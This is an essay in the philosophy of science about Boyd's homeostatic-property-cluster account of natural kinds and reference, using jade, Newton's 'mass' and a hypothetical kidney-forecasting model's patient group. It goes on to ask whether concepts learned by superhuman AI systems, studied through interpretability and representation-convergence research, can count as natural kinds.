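For Boyd, a term refers to a kind if it meets two conditions, as "sodium" does in chemistry. First, causal relations make what people say with the term tend to be roughly true of the kind (*epistemic access*). Second, this tendency, together with the kind's causal powers, explains why inferences that use the term succeed (*accommodation*). Epistemic access is not enough by itself, as astrology shows. Birth certificates help to ensure that what people say about the birthdays of "Leos" is mostly true, but knowing that someone is a Leo tells an astrologer almost nothing else about her, so there are hardly any successful inferences to explain.

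Neither condition requires anyone to know what defines the kind. Antoine Lavoisier, one of the discoverers of oxygen, believed that it was the source of all acids. He was wrong, since hydrochloric acid contains none. But oxygen was what combined with the metals he heated and the substances he burned, so much of what he said about it was true. His predictions of how much a metal would weigh after heating were right because of how oxygen behaves.

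In *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, Iikawa and Sasaki use Lavoisier's term "oxygen" to argue against Stathis Psillos's theory that a term refers to whatever fits the core causal description people associate with it. The theory explains why "phlogiston" refers to nothing, because no substance both causes burning and escapes during it. But Lavoisier described oxygen as the source of all acids, and no element is, so Psillos seems to have to say that Lavoisier's "oxygen" referred to nothing either.

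A practice can also correct its own descriptions. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the example of fever. Feeling hot, thermometer readings, calibration standards and estimates of normal body temperature have adjusted one another over time, and the word has stayed useful because these checks expose mistakes. In *Rethinking natural kinds, reference and truth*, Boyd (2021) regarded reference as the result of such adjustment between a practice and the causes it deals with. People's beliefs and intentions contribute because they affect how people use a term, but the beliefs can be wrong about what defines the kind.

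A tendency towards rough truth is a weak requirement, however, and a term can meet it for more than one kind at once.

### One word for two minerals

Chinese carvers had worked nephrite for thousands of years before large amounts of a different mineral, jadeite, began to arrive from Burma in the eighteenth century. Both can be green, and both are hard to break because their tiny crystals interlock, so much of what people said about "jade" was true of each. In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that the two differ in composition. Nephrite is mainly a silicate of calcium and magnesium, with a density of about 3.0 grams per cubic centimetre, while jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium, with a density of about 3.3. Someone who had measured the density of fifty pieces of nephrite and expected the next piece of jade to match would have been off by about 10% if that piece was jadeite.

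It is hard to say which of the minerals "jade" referred to before 1863. The philosopher Hartry Field, whose view Iikawa and Sasaki discuss, suggested an answer for a similar case, Newton's word "mass". Modern physicists distinguish a body's *proper mass*, which does not depend on its speed, from its *relativistic mass*, which increases with speed. Newton thought that a body's mass is the same at any speed, which is true of proper mass, and that its momentum is its mass times its velocity, which is true of relativistic mass. At 90% of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is 2.3 times the proper mass, but at the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, the two differ by only about five parts in a billion, so none of Newton's observations could have connected his word to one rather than the other. Field concluded that "mass" *partially* referred to both.

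Group 17 could be like jade. If scarring caused the decline in 600 of the 900 patients and stopping a drug caused it in the other 300, restarting the drug would prevent the decline in a third of the group. A doctor who told each patient the chance of benefiting was one in three would be right on average, but the drug would certainly help some patients and not help others at all. At a hospital that had never prescribed the drug, giving it would help nobody. "Group 17" would still be projectible for a sudden decline, which both causes produce, as long as both continued.

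Reference can be even more muddled in the social sciences, because social kinds change, overlap and do not always show their typical properties. Economists who study "informal work" may be counting both people who cannot find a registered job and people who avoid one to pay less tax. In a recession the first group will grow, but the second may not. Sociologists may also be studying some of the same people under another name. One category can therefore refer partly to several kinds, and several categories can refer to the same kind. Social scientists can reduce the muddle by leaving their categories open to revision and continuing to interact with the people they study, but they can't remove it by choosing a stricter definition at the start.

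Iikawa and Sasaki object that partial reference gives up an important idea, that people can misapply a word even when nobody at the time could detect the mistake. They use Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a planet whose rivers contain XYZ, a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition. In the sixteenth century nobody could have told the two liquids apart, but most philosophers who discuss the case think that a sixteenth-century traveller who called XYZ "water" would have been mistaken. If her word partially referred to both liquids, what she said was neither true nor false.

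Their own proposal is that later researchers help determine what earlier speakers referred to. Chemists eventually described water as mainly H₂O, and that description makes the traveller's statement false. On this view, future kidney specialists could likewise settle whether the model was right to put someone in group 17.

One difficulty is that later usage may depend on accidents. In an example by Mark Wilson that Iikawa and Sasaki retell, people on an isolated island see an aeroplane for the first time, in flight, and call it a bird. If they had first found it crashed, they would have called it a house. It seems odd that either event could show what their ancestors had meant by "bird". Iikawa and Sasaki count only the decisions of relevant theorists, which excludes some accidents, but someone then has to say which theorists are relevant. A later decision about words also can't change what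 is happening in a patient's kidneys today, so it can't make the present forecast more or less reliable.

### Tiger, mammal or animal

Even when only one animal is present, it is unclear what a new word for it refers to. Suppose an explorer points at a tiger and gives it a name that she intends to use for others of the same kind. The animal is a tiger, but also a cat, a mammal and a vertebrate, so pointing at it does not settle whether she named it as a tiger or as, say, a mammal. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, after the Latin for "as".

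An essentialist might answer that each kind has its own essence and that the explorer intends a certain level of generality. Iikawa and Sasaki point out that this works only if everything belongs to a single hierarchy of kinds, in which she can pick out a level. But scientists use kinds that cross such hierarchies. A *Newtonian fluid*, for example, has a viscosity that does not change with the force applied to it, so water and air both qualify though they are chemically very different.

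Boyd's accommodation condition offers a better answer because it also takes into account what people infer. If the explorer and her companions use the new word to predict stripes and solitary hunting, facts about tigers explain their success. Facts about mammals in general do not, since whales have no stripes. If they used the word only to predict that the females produce milk, the fact that tigers are mammals would explain their success just as well. Under this condition, a word's reference therefore narrows as people use it for more inferences. The reference of a new concept that has supported only one sort of prediction is much less settled.

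The mechanisms that sustain a species also operate at different levels. *Reply to Boyd on Historical Kinds and the Special Sciences* (2014) accepts that one animal can fall under several natural kinds, and leaves open which of them biologists should call species. The homeostasis it describes is in the gene pool of a sexually reproducing species. The gene pool stays stable over time because any new gene has to meet very strict requirements. This mechanism operates on a population over many generations, while the genes that produce stripes act inside each tiger as it develops. Someone who expects the next tiger to be striped is relying on both mechanisms.

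In medicine, a mechanism at one level can be present without the mechanism at another. Suppose all 900 patients in group 17 carry a gene variant that makes their small blood vessels scar. The woman of 52 has the scarring but not the variant, because something else damaged her vessels. Her son-in-law has the variant but no scarring yet. If group 17 tracks scarring, she belongs to it and he does not, and if it tracks the variant, the reverse is true. The 900 cases can't settle which one the group tracks, because all the patients have both.

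A doctor predicting whose kidneys will fail in the next few years should group patients by their scarring, while a genetic counsellor advising the son-in-law about his children should use the variant. They need different categories, though neither is wrong about kidneys or genes.

### Where does a mechanism end?

So far the mechanisms themselves have been clear, and only the connection between them and a word has been in doubt. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that human perspectives enter into the mechanisms too. Defenders of the HPC account present it as a middle way between essentialism and the view that kinds are mere conventions, because mechanisms, and not people, hold the clusters together. Craver replies that convention plays a part in three decisions about mechanisms, and that no one can eliminate it. Each decision has a counterpart in the kidney clinic:

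- **Which mechanism defines the kind?** De Canson defines a disease by the process that sustains it in the patient's body. Someone who wants to prevent the disease may care more about whatever starts that process.
- **When are two mechanisms of the same type?** High blood pressure and an immune attack can both scar the kidney's filters. That may be one mechanism to a doctor planning dialysis, but they are two to a doctor choosing a drug that suppresses the immune system.
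- **Where does one mechanism end and another begin?** If stopping a drug causes the decline, a pharmacologist may count only what happens in the body as the mechanism. A hospital manager may include the policy of stopping the drug after three years.

Craver concludes that the account may not be free enough of convention to settle scientists' disputes about which kinds there are. A defender could hope that the facts would settle some of them, for instance by showing which parts of the brain can work without which others. Craver's earlier paper *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* discusses a patient known as H. M. Surgeons removed the hippocampus from both sides of his brain to relieve life-threatening seizures. He could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but he still improved with practice at new skills, such as tracing a shape that he could see only in a mirror. Neuroscientists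 now distinguish *declarative* memory, for facts and events, from *procedural* memory, for skills. On Craver's analysis, however, losing one ability while keeping another does not always justify splitting a kind, because that depends on how the brain realises the capacity.

Taylor (2018), in *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds*, describes a similar disagreement about concepts in psychology, between Edouard Machery and Daniel Weiskopf. They agree that people store at least three sorts of concept, and that each sort is a natural kind. For "dog", a person may have a *prototype*, which lists typical features; some *exemplars*, which are memories of particular dogs; and a *theory* of why dogs are as they are. Weiskopf thinks that concepts as a whole also form a natural kind. Machery denies this and would drop "concept" from psychology.

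Weiskopf points out that people combine concepts of all these sorts into thoughts, as they combine "wooden" and "spoon". Machery replies that prototypes, exemplars and theories probably do different jobs in these combinations. Weiskopf adds that people keep all of them in long-term memory, and Machery answers that the rules for storing and retrieving them probably differ. Weiskopf also thinks that people acquire prototypes and exemplars through a single mechanism, but Machery thinks it is a single mechanism only on a very coarse description.

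Taylor argues that the homeostatic property cluster (HPC) account can't determine which of several candidate mechanisms a concept tracks. It requires a kind to have a "large" number of shared properties, but doesn't specify how many are enough or how finely to describe the properties and mechanisms. Paul Griffiths has argued that psychologists should stop using the category "emotion" because the states it covers are too dissimilar, and Taylor thinks this debate has stalled for the same reasons. Taylor proposes instead to examine how psychologists use such categories in predictions and explanations. He concludes that it is indeterminate whether emotions are natural kinds, and likewise for concepts.

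Psychologists can investigate whether a finding about prototypes extends to exemplars without first deciding how many kinds of concept there are. Suppose a psychologist finds that people's prototypes fade when they don't use them for a year, and wonders whether their exemplars fade too. Machery's finer description gives her a reason for caution, since different rules of storage might produce different rates of forgetting. Weiskopf could agree with her and still call concepts a kind. Whether her finding extends to exemplars depends on what they share with prototypes that affects forgetting.

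*What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* (2011), which Craver co-wrote, argues that psychiatric disorders are objectively grounded in the causal structure of the mind and brain, and so are not arbitrary categories. It describes them as fuzzy sets, with central and marginal members, that depend on interacting mechanisms at several levels. On this view, it may be a mistake to ask which single mechanism a diagnosis tracks. That seems right where the levels reinforce one another, but it would not help the specialist decide what to do about the woman with scarring and no gene variant.

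### Kinds for a purpose

Boyd made kinds relative to a disciplinary matrix, so his account already allows the doctor and the genetic counsellor to classify the same patients differently.

Biological classification is a less tidy example. Ereshefsky and Reydon took species that have only just divided as evidence that some scientific kinds do not serve induction. Chakravartty replies that biologists classify branches of the tree of life to explain how selection and genetic drift act on each branch and to infer its past. For these purposes, "descended from a certain ancestor" is a projectible predicate. It is less useful to a vet who wants to know what dose of a drug an animal can tolerate, and who can treat two new branches as one while the animals in them remain physically alike.

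If purposes can change what counts as a kind, someone could rescue any failed category by changing the purpose. Reynolds tries to prevent this in a single-author preprint about which sources of correction keep a language model's output accurate, not about diseases. He argues that a field's interests determine which similarities and changes matter, and the world then determines whether a classification supports induction under those conditions. In his words, "Interests select the projective claim, not its truth." For this to work, researchers have to state, before they see the results, what they want to predict, for which task, under which changes of circumstance, and what would count as failure.

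The kidney specialist could announce that she will use group 17 to predict a sudden decline at hospitals that supplied no training data, whatever they prescribe. She would also commit to giving up the claim if fewer than 60% of the group decline by the fifth year. If only 20 out of 50 do, the claim has failed, and she can't save it by saying she meant only hospitals with a certain prescribing policy. She may propose that narrower claim, but she has to test it on new patients.

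Reynolds's rule stops people from adjusting their purposes to fit the evidence, but it doesn't always pick out one mechanism. Jadeite and nephrite are both tough, so wanting a stone that will not shatter gives someone no reason to prefer either as the meaning of "jade". The choice doesn't affect predictions that serve that purpose, but it matters when she wants to know something new, such as how much a carving will weigh.

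Chakravartty thinks philosophers who make such concessions to human interests have abandoned realism about kinds. He calls something mind-independent if it exists whether or not anyone thinks it does. Bird's nests and many properties of minds are plausibly mind-independent in this sense, but money is not, because nothing would be money if nobody thought of it as money. A realist about kinds holds that the categories themselves are mind-independent, while a conventionalist holds that people's thinking is part of what makes something a kind.

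Realists and conventionalists can agree that genuine kinds support successful induction. Realists explain this success by saying that people have found divisions that were already in nature, while conventionalists say that people have made categories that suit their purposes. On Chakravartty's view, a philosopher who defines kinds by their helpfulness to human induction has in effect chosen the conventionalist explanation, whatever she calls her position. Some philosophers might try to avoid this result by extending realism into what he calls *hyperrealism*, but he argues that this position faces a fatal dilemma about what naturalness is. He allows that other forms of realism may survive and make talk of kinds objective; for example, a conventionalist about diseases can still be a realist about scar tissue.

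Boyd's defenders can reply that a category can depend on human purposes without depending on whether anyone thinks it exists. Whether a mushroom is poisonous to humans depends on what human bodies are like, but death caps were poisonous to humans before anyone suspected it. Likewise, scarring could have been a good basis for predicting kidney failure before there were any doctors. Chakravartty might accept this and still deny that the patients with scarring form a kind in nature itself. Boyd would probably not have minded, because he thought it misleading to ask whether kinds are real apart from what referring to them contributes to accommodation.

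None of this affects whether the woman's kidneys will fail. But if no single division is the natural one, there may be no complete answer to which mechanism group 17 tracks until someone says what the group is for.

### Whose purposes, if the user is a machine?

When doctors define a disease, it is fairly clear whose purposes count, but no doctor defined group 17. It might seem that no purpose was involved and the model just found a group that was already in the records.

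Researchers often use *cluster analysis*, a family of methods for sorting data into groups, to try to discover real divisions. In *What are the true clusters?*, the statistician Hennig (2018) warns them not to expect the data alone to reveal any. They can usually divide the same objects into real categories in many ways, and some real categories leave no clusters in the data. Men and women, for example, may give much the same answers to a survey of attitudes.

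The choice of method also matters. Suppose one species in a valley has a nest at every kilometre from 0 to 9, and another has nests at kilometres 12 and 13. A method that splits the nests at the widest gap puts the boundary between 9 and 12, which is correct. *K-means*, set to find two groups, instead makes them compact by minimising the total of the squared distances between each nest and the centre of its group. The correct boundary gives a total of 83, but a boundary between kilometres 6 and 7 gives 54.8, so k-means assigns three nests to the wrong species. Hennig gives this as a reason not to use k-means for species that are spread over a large area. K-means would suit a ranger who wanted to put two feeding stations close to the nests.

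Hennig is a constructivist who thinks people construct their categories under pressure from a reality outside their control. A realist can still accept his practical advice. Someone who wants to find species has to know how species membership would show up in the data and choose a method that responds to it.

Engineers make a similar choice when they decide how to score a model's errors during training. If they score the average error in predicted kidney function over five years, the model's score improves most when it groups patients whose readings follow similar curves. If they score only whether it identifies the patients who will need dialysis, it can group patients with very different curves. Group 17 might appear under one scoring method and not the other, even though the patients are the same.

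Boyd's conditions require a standard of success, because accommodation is about inferences that succeed. The scoring provides that standard for the model's forecasts. We could therefore treat the training tasks as a very narrow disciplinary matrix. This extends Boyd's idea, since his matrices consist of people's practices, but it doesn't require the model to have purposes of its own.

The engineers' standard may differ from the doctor's. If scarring and prescriptions always went together at the training hospitals, a grouping that followed either would have earned the same score, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know which one it follows. So group 17 could be a good category for the engineers' task but a poor one for medicine, just as a branch of the tree of life can be a good category for an evolutionary biologist but a poor one for a vet. Stating the doctor's purpose in advance,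 as Reynolds recommends, makes clear what she needs the grouping to track, but what it actually tracks depends on the records and the training.

People can close such a gap gradually, as doctors did with fever, by changing how they use a word when it leads to mistakes. Reynolds points out that a language model can inherit the effects of past corrections through its training text and still have no way to be corrected by new mistakes. New mistakes don't correct the kidney model either once the engineers have frozen its weights. If the doctors find that group 17 misleads them about treatment, they can stop using it or retrain the model, but the grouping won't change on its own.

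If most purposes led to the same category, it would matter less whose purposes had shaped it. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, argues that natural kinds are categories that many different purposes lead to. Many features occur together in the same individuals, and those individuals play many roles in larger systems, so people with different aims end up with the same categories. A cook, a vet and a zoologist all have reason to distinguish chickens from ducks. Franklin-Hall considers purposes beyond those people have now, but she still takes kinds to be relative to us in the end.

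Someone who trains a model to predict kidney function might then find a category that is also useful to a surgeon, a pharmacologist and a geneticist. This is more likely if the patients in group 17 share many features that matter in many ways, as people with multiple sclerosis do. It is unlikely if the group is useful only for the one forecast the engineers trained the model to make.

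## Could a concept learned by a superhuman system qualify?

A category could be useful for many purposes even if only a machine had ever used it. The kidney model predicts better than specialists, so in this narrow field it is a *superhuman system*, an AI system that outperforms the best human experts. But it may do so only because it weighs familiar test results more consistently, just as a pocket calculator beats every mathematician at long division using only familiar arithmetic, so its accuracy doesn't show that it has found a new kind. To qualify, group 17 would have to meet Boyd's two conditions, which he wrote for words that people use.

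### Can an internal pattern do the work of a kind term?

Under the first condition, causal relations make what people say with a term roughly true of a kind. People don't make statements with a pattern inside a network, so the best substitutes are the forecasts the model makes when the pattern is active. For example, the model might predict that a patient will stay stable for three years and then decline suddenly. That prediction may or may not be roughly true of patients with a certain kind of scarring.

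In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) proposes two tests for whether part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active when the network receives instances of the concept, and removing or altering it must change the predictions that depend on the concept. For example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can't add without it. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some concepts that people have and some that no person uses, but that they don't store these concepts in single units. Boyd's account is compatible with this conclusion, since scarring could regulate a pattern spread over thousands of units as well as it could regulate one.

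A pattern can respond reliably to something and still contribute nothing to a model's forecasts. Suppose one pattern is active for exactly the patients born in winter, and switching it off leaves every forecast unchanged. Then there is no success for it to explain, much as astrologers have hardly any successes for "Leo" to explain. But suppose that switching off the group 17 pattern cuts the number of correct forecasts for the 900 patients from 780 to 350. This pattern contributes to the model's success. Boyd's second condition also requires the pattern's connection with a particular kind to explain that success. The drop doesn't show this, because it could be the same whether the pattern followed the scarring or the hospitals' prescriptions.

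Philosophers of mind have a similar difficulty, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) takes from Jerry Fodor. A person's brain may enter the same state when she sees a dog and when she sees a horse in poor light. If the state represented whatever caused it, it would represent dogs or badly lit horses, and she could never mistake a horse for a dog. One common answer is that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that natural selection gave it this function. Networks did not evolve, but Landau and Keren cite Nicholas Shea's version of the theory, in which learning from feedback can also create such functions. Training might therefore give the group 17 pattern the function of indicating whatever made the forecasts come true. But if all 900 patients had the scarring and had also stopped the drug, the pattern could still have the function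 of indicating either one.

On Shea's view, a system's past matters to what its states represent, but not to how well anyone can predict with them. If lightning assembled an exact copy of the trained kidney model, the copy's patterns would at first have no settled content on Shea's view, but its forecast for the 52-year-old woman would be as good as the original's.

The philosopher Florian Boge doubts that networks learn concepts. As Freiesleben reports, Boge thinks they develop "functional concept proxies", which play the inferential role of a concept in some contexts without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts. But he accepts that some of these proxies may stand in for scientific concepts that people have not learned.

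Doctors could avoid this dispute by adopting the engineers' label, "Group 17", and using the model as they use a thermometer. The label would then be a term in a human practice, and doctors would rely on the model to determine when to apply it. Boyd's conditions would apply to the term in the usual way, and whether it met them would depend on what the model responded to.

### Must a robust system learn causes?

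A mathematical result gives us reason to expect some very capable systems to respond to causes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes in enough ways must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. An agent here is anything that chooses among options to score well, including a program that issues forecasts.

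In this set-up, the environment is a collection of variables, some of which cause others. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision. An *intervention* changes a variable from outside, as when hospitals stop a drug for every patient. Interventions can also be mixed, so that one happens with probability p and another happens otherwise. The agent knows about the change but can't retrain. Its *regret* is how far its expected score falls below the best possible one.

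If the agent's regret is zero under every mixture of interventions, someone who saw only its decisions could work out which of the variables behind the score cause which others, and with what probabilities. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate. Its errors grow roughly in proportion to the regret, and it may leave out weak causal links.

A simplified example shows how decisions can reveal causes. An agent has to forecast "decline" or "no decline" for a patient and scores a point if it is right. With probability p the hospital stops her drug, and otherwise it gives her a treatment that is certain to prevent the decline. If stopping the drug leads to a decline with probability q, her overall chance of a decline is p × q. The best forecast changes from "no decline" to "decline" when this chance passes one half:

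p × q = 0.5

If the agent switches its forecast at p = 0.625, its decisions fit a q of 0.8. We can then repeat the test with the hospital continuing the drug where it previously stopped it. If scarring causes the decline whatever the hospital prescribes, a good agent will again switch at 0.625. If stopping the drug caused the decline, and patients who stay on it rarely decline, a good agent will never switch. We can observe which of these the agent does without looking inside it.

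Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. She can't experiment on them, so to keep making good decisions she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. Any medical AI that could do the same would need a similarly accurate causal model.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

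- The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its score. This covers forecasting a decline but not treating one. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend further, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a later paper whose title announces such an extension.
- The best decision must depend on what the environment is like, since otherwise an agent could do well without knowing anything about it.
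- There are exceptions, but only in environments whose probabilities happen to balance in very particular ways.
- The agent must do well under interventions on all the environment's variables, including any it doesn't observe.

Doing well under every intervention is a very strong requirement, and the kidney model's test score provides little evidence that the model could meet it, because the engineers tested it on patients from the same hospitals, where nobody had intervened on anything. Richens and Everitt think that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have learned part of the causal structure, but someone would have to find out which part.

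Even a system that far surpasses human doctors may also be unable to learn the causal structure from its training data, because records of two variables usually show how often they occur together but not which causes the other. Freiesleben notes that networks trained in the ordinary way exploit any correlation that improves their predictions. One network learned to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background of the photographs.

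The theorem also assumes that someone has already chosen the variables that describe the environment. It shows that a robust agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model of those variables, but it doesn't show that the network has a separate pattern for each variable or that the variables correspond to natural kinds.

Richens and Everitt hope that people can extract causal models from capable systems. They cite a finding that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes accurately, had not improved scientists' understanding of the biochemistry behind folding. Their theorem guarantees that a system like AlphaFold contains a causal model to extract only if the system also predicts well when someone intervenes in the folding process.

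### Do different systems form the same groups?

If group 17 were an accident of one network's training, other networks would probably not form it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks with different designs, training data and types of input represent things in increasingly similar ways as they improve, and suggests that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If this is right, capable systems may arrive at the same categories from different training tasks, much as Franklin-Hall thinks people with different purposes do.

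To measure such agreement, researchers can give one network a set of pictures and another network the captions. For each picture they find the items that the first network represents most similarly, its nearest neighbours, and they check how many of these are also neighbours of its caption in the second network. With n items and k neighbours each, two unrelated networks would share this fraction of neighbours by chance:

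k / (n − 1)

With 1,000 items and 10 neighbours, that is about 1%. Other measures are global, comparing the similarities among all the items at once.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that global scores can rise for reasons unrelated to agreement between networks. Networks that use more numbers to represent each item get higher scores even when they are unrelated. Networks with more layers also tend to score higher, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs to choose from, while two 48-layer networks give 2,304. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one network so that any remaining match was due to chance, and used the resulting scores as a baseline. Most of the global convergence disappeared.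 The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying this correction to the best match over all layers can remove a trend that is present at particular layers. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When the researchers compared layers at a fixed depth, larger language models still showed more global agreement after correction, so the researchers regard global convergence as an open question.

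*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes agreement about relations from agreement about distances. According to Shi and colleagues, it also finds relational agreement on a global scale, using the shortest set of links that joins all the items. But in their own pairs of vision and language models, about 88% of the links the two networks shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the evidence about neighbours.

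Agreement about which cases are most alike may be enough for many inductions. Two doctors can make the same prediction for a patient if they compare her with the same earlier patients, even if they disagree about how similar she is to each of them. So if several independently built models grouped the 52-year-old woman with the same 900 people, that would be some evidence that the grouping was not an accident.

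Agreement between models would be weaker evidence that the group was a natural kind, because models trained at hospitals with the same prescribing policy could all follow that policy. Landau and Keren argue more generally that networks may develop similar structures because those structures are useful, without converging on reality. Agreement between two networks also can't determine what either one represents. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on what the networks are converging towards. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations could not converge to a statistical model of reality, because such a model isn't a representation.

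Some of the agreement may come from how people train networks. Shi and colleagues proved that, in two simple types of model, the training procedure or objective determines which kinds of agreement occur reliably. Several of their predictions failed for trained networks that did not meet the proofs' assumptions, so the size of this effect in large systems is uncertain.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

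Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses around the sun, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned something like Newton's explanation.

Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting suns and trained a network of 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in orbits from our solar system. A system that already used Newton's concepts should have needed few examples, but the forces this network predicted were badly wrong.

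Vafa and colleagues repeated the exercise with the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none of them was Newton's. In one, the force depended on the mass of one body and not on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

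Richens and Everitt describe how earlier researchers read the state of the board from inside a network that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, and changed its predicted moves by altering that internal pattern. Vafa and colleagues also tested whether such networks relied on the board when they learned new tasks. When they trained one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its mistaken board frequently matched the real ones. The networks tended to treat different boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves, which is useful for predicting the next move but not for counting the pieces.

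Group 17 could be similarly narrow, but Vafa and colleagues used small networks with narrow training, so their results don't show what much larger systems learn.

The failure on orbits also turned out to depend on design choices. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, pointed out that Vafa's network received positions as arbitrary labels, so it first had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this poorly. They built networks that received ordinary coordinates, and varied how many past positions each network could see. By Newton's laws, a planet's next position r after a short interval Δt depends on its last two positions and on the acceleration a that gravity produces:

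r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

A network that sees only two positions therefore has to work out something like the acceleration. One that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. Liu and colleagues tested how well a simple linear formula could read each quantity from inside the networks, with 1 again meaning a perfect fit:

| Past positions the network could see | Fit for the force | Fit for the shape of the ellipse |
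|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network that used ellipses made more accurate predictions, because a curve through 100 points is less sensitive to small errors than a calculation from two points.

Boyd requires a mechanism in the world, but the system making the prediction doesn't need to contain a copy of it. Projectible concepts were therefore not limited to the network with two positions. Gravity keeps each simulated planet on its ellipse, so it regulates the pattern for the ellipse's size and explains why forecasts that use the pattern succeed. "Has an orbit of this size" is projectible for a planet's future positions even in a system that has no concept of force.

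Newton's law applies to more cases than the ellipse does. If a passing star disturbed the planet, the old ellipse would predict its path poorly, but Newton's law would still apply. Liu and colleagues speculate that a system needs concepts like Newton's law to handle cases very unlike its training data. If so, a system could achieve a superhuman score on familiar cases with a concept like the ellipse.

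Liu and colleagues also had the advantage of already knowing the form of Newton's laws. That is why they restricted their network to two positions, and they knew which quantities to look for inside it. Kidney specialists have no such equation for the decline of the 900 patients in group 17.

### Corrections that a new concept can't inherit

The orbit networks learned from simulations, but many AI systems learn largely from human text and can inherit the effects of corrections its writers made. Reynolds adds the condition that the writers made those corrections to fit the facts. A model trained on propaganda would instead inherit patterns that writers adjusted to please an audience or a party.

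This is a particular problem for concepts that humans have never used. No doctor has ever made a prediction from "group 17", found that it was wrong and changed how she used the term. The texts therefore contain few corrections that bear directly on the group, even if they are reliable about familiar categories. Some corrections may still help indirectly, because the group is defined by readings that doctors have learned to measure well.

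The recorded outcomes provided another kind of correction during training. Reynolds accepts that such an independent check can correct a model, but only about what it covers and only while it is running. The records covered whether patients declined but didn't cover why they declined.

After training, a new mistake can improve later forecasts only through what Reynolds calls *live* correction. The people or programs that use the model must receive information about the mistake and recognise it as one, using a check that doesn't repeat the model's own error. They must also know what went wrong and change something in time to help. A clinic that compares forecasts with new blood tests meets most of these conditions, but it corrects nothing if it never acts on the differences.

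Othello is a favourable case for learning from records because a complete list of moves determines where every piece is, whereas a patient's file doesn't settle the condition of the small blood vessels in her kidneys. Reynolds expects networks to develop weaker internal models where success depends on facts missing from the records. A tissue sample could supply one of those facts, but only if someone took it and let the result affect how the clinic used the model.

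A concept can be projectible without being continually corrected. If group 17 tracks the scarring today, forecasts based on it will stay accurate as long as scarring produces the same readings and the same decline. But a frozen model can't make the continuing adjustments that Boyd thought reference depends on, so if a new blood analyser changed the readings, group 17 could stop matching the scarring.

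### Concepts from chess and arithmetic

AlphaZero is an AI system that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes how researchers searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lacked. They compared its games with human games and found features absent from the human ones. They kept a candidate concept only if the comparison suggested that it was new and they could teach it to another AI agent.

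Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four performed better afterwards. Four players is a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions. Still, the result is some evidence that people can learn concepts that a superhuman system found first.

These concepts have no causal mechanism behind them in Boyd's sense. In a chess fork, for example, one piece attacks two others at once. When a knight forks the king and queen, the opponent must deal with the threat to the king and usually loses the queen. That follows from the rules, whether the pieces are wooden or images on a screen. The first clause of Boyd's definition excludes properties that go together for purely logical reasons, so forks are not an HPC kind, even though "is a fork" is an excellent predicate to project from one position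 to another.

Formal concepts, such as those in arithmetic, can also be bad ones to project. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39. It fails at n = 40, where it gives 1,681, or 41 × 41, though someone who had checked the first 40 cases might well expect another prime. In contrast, the sums of the first odd numbers (1, then 1 + 3 = 4, then 1 + 3 + 5 = 9) are always square numbers, because each new odd number is exactly what it takes to add a row and a column to the previous square. This gives the pattern of squares a non-causal reason to continue, which the pattern of primes lacks.

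A defender of Boyd could reply that he was explaining induction in empirical sciences, where causes do matter. That seems right, but then some concepts that a superhuman system might learn could qualify without being HPC kinds. A chess concept needs the rules to connect its instances with their consequences, as the medical concept needs a process in the body. Slater's idea of stability covers both, since the chess fork stays the same with any players or equipment and would change only if someone changed the rules.

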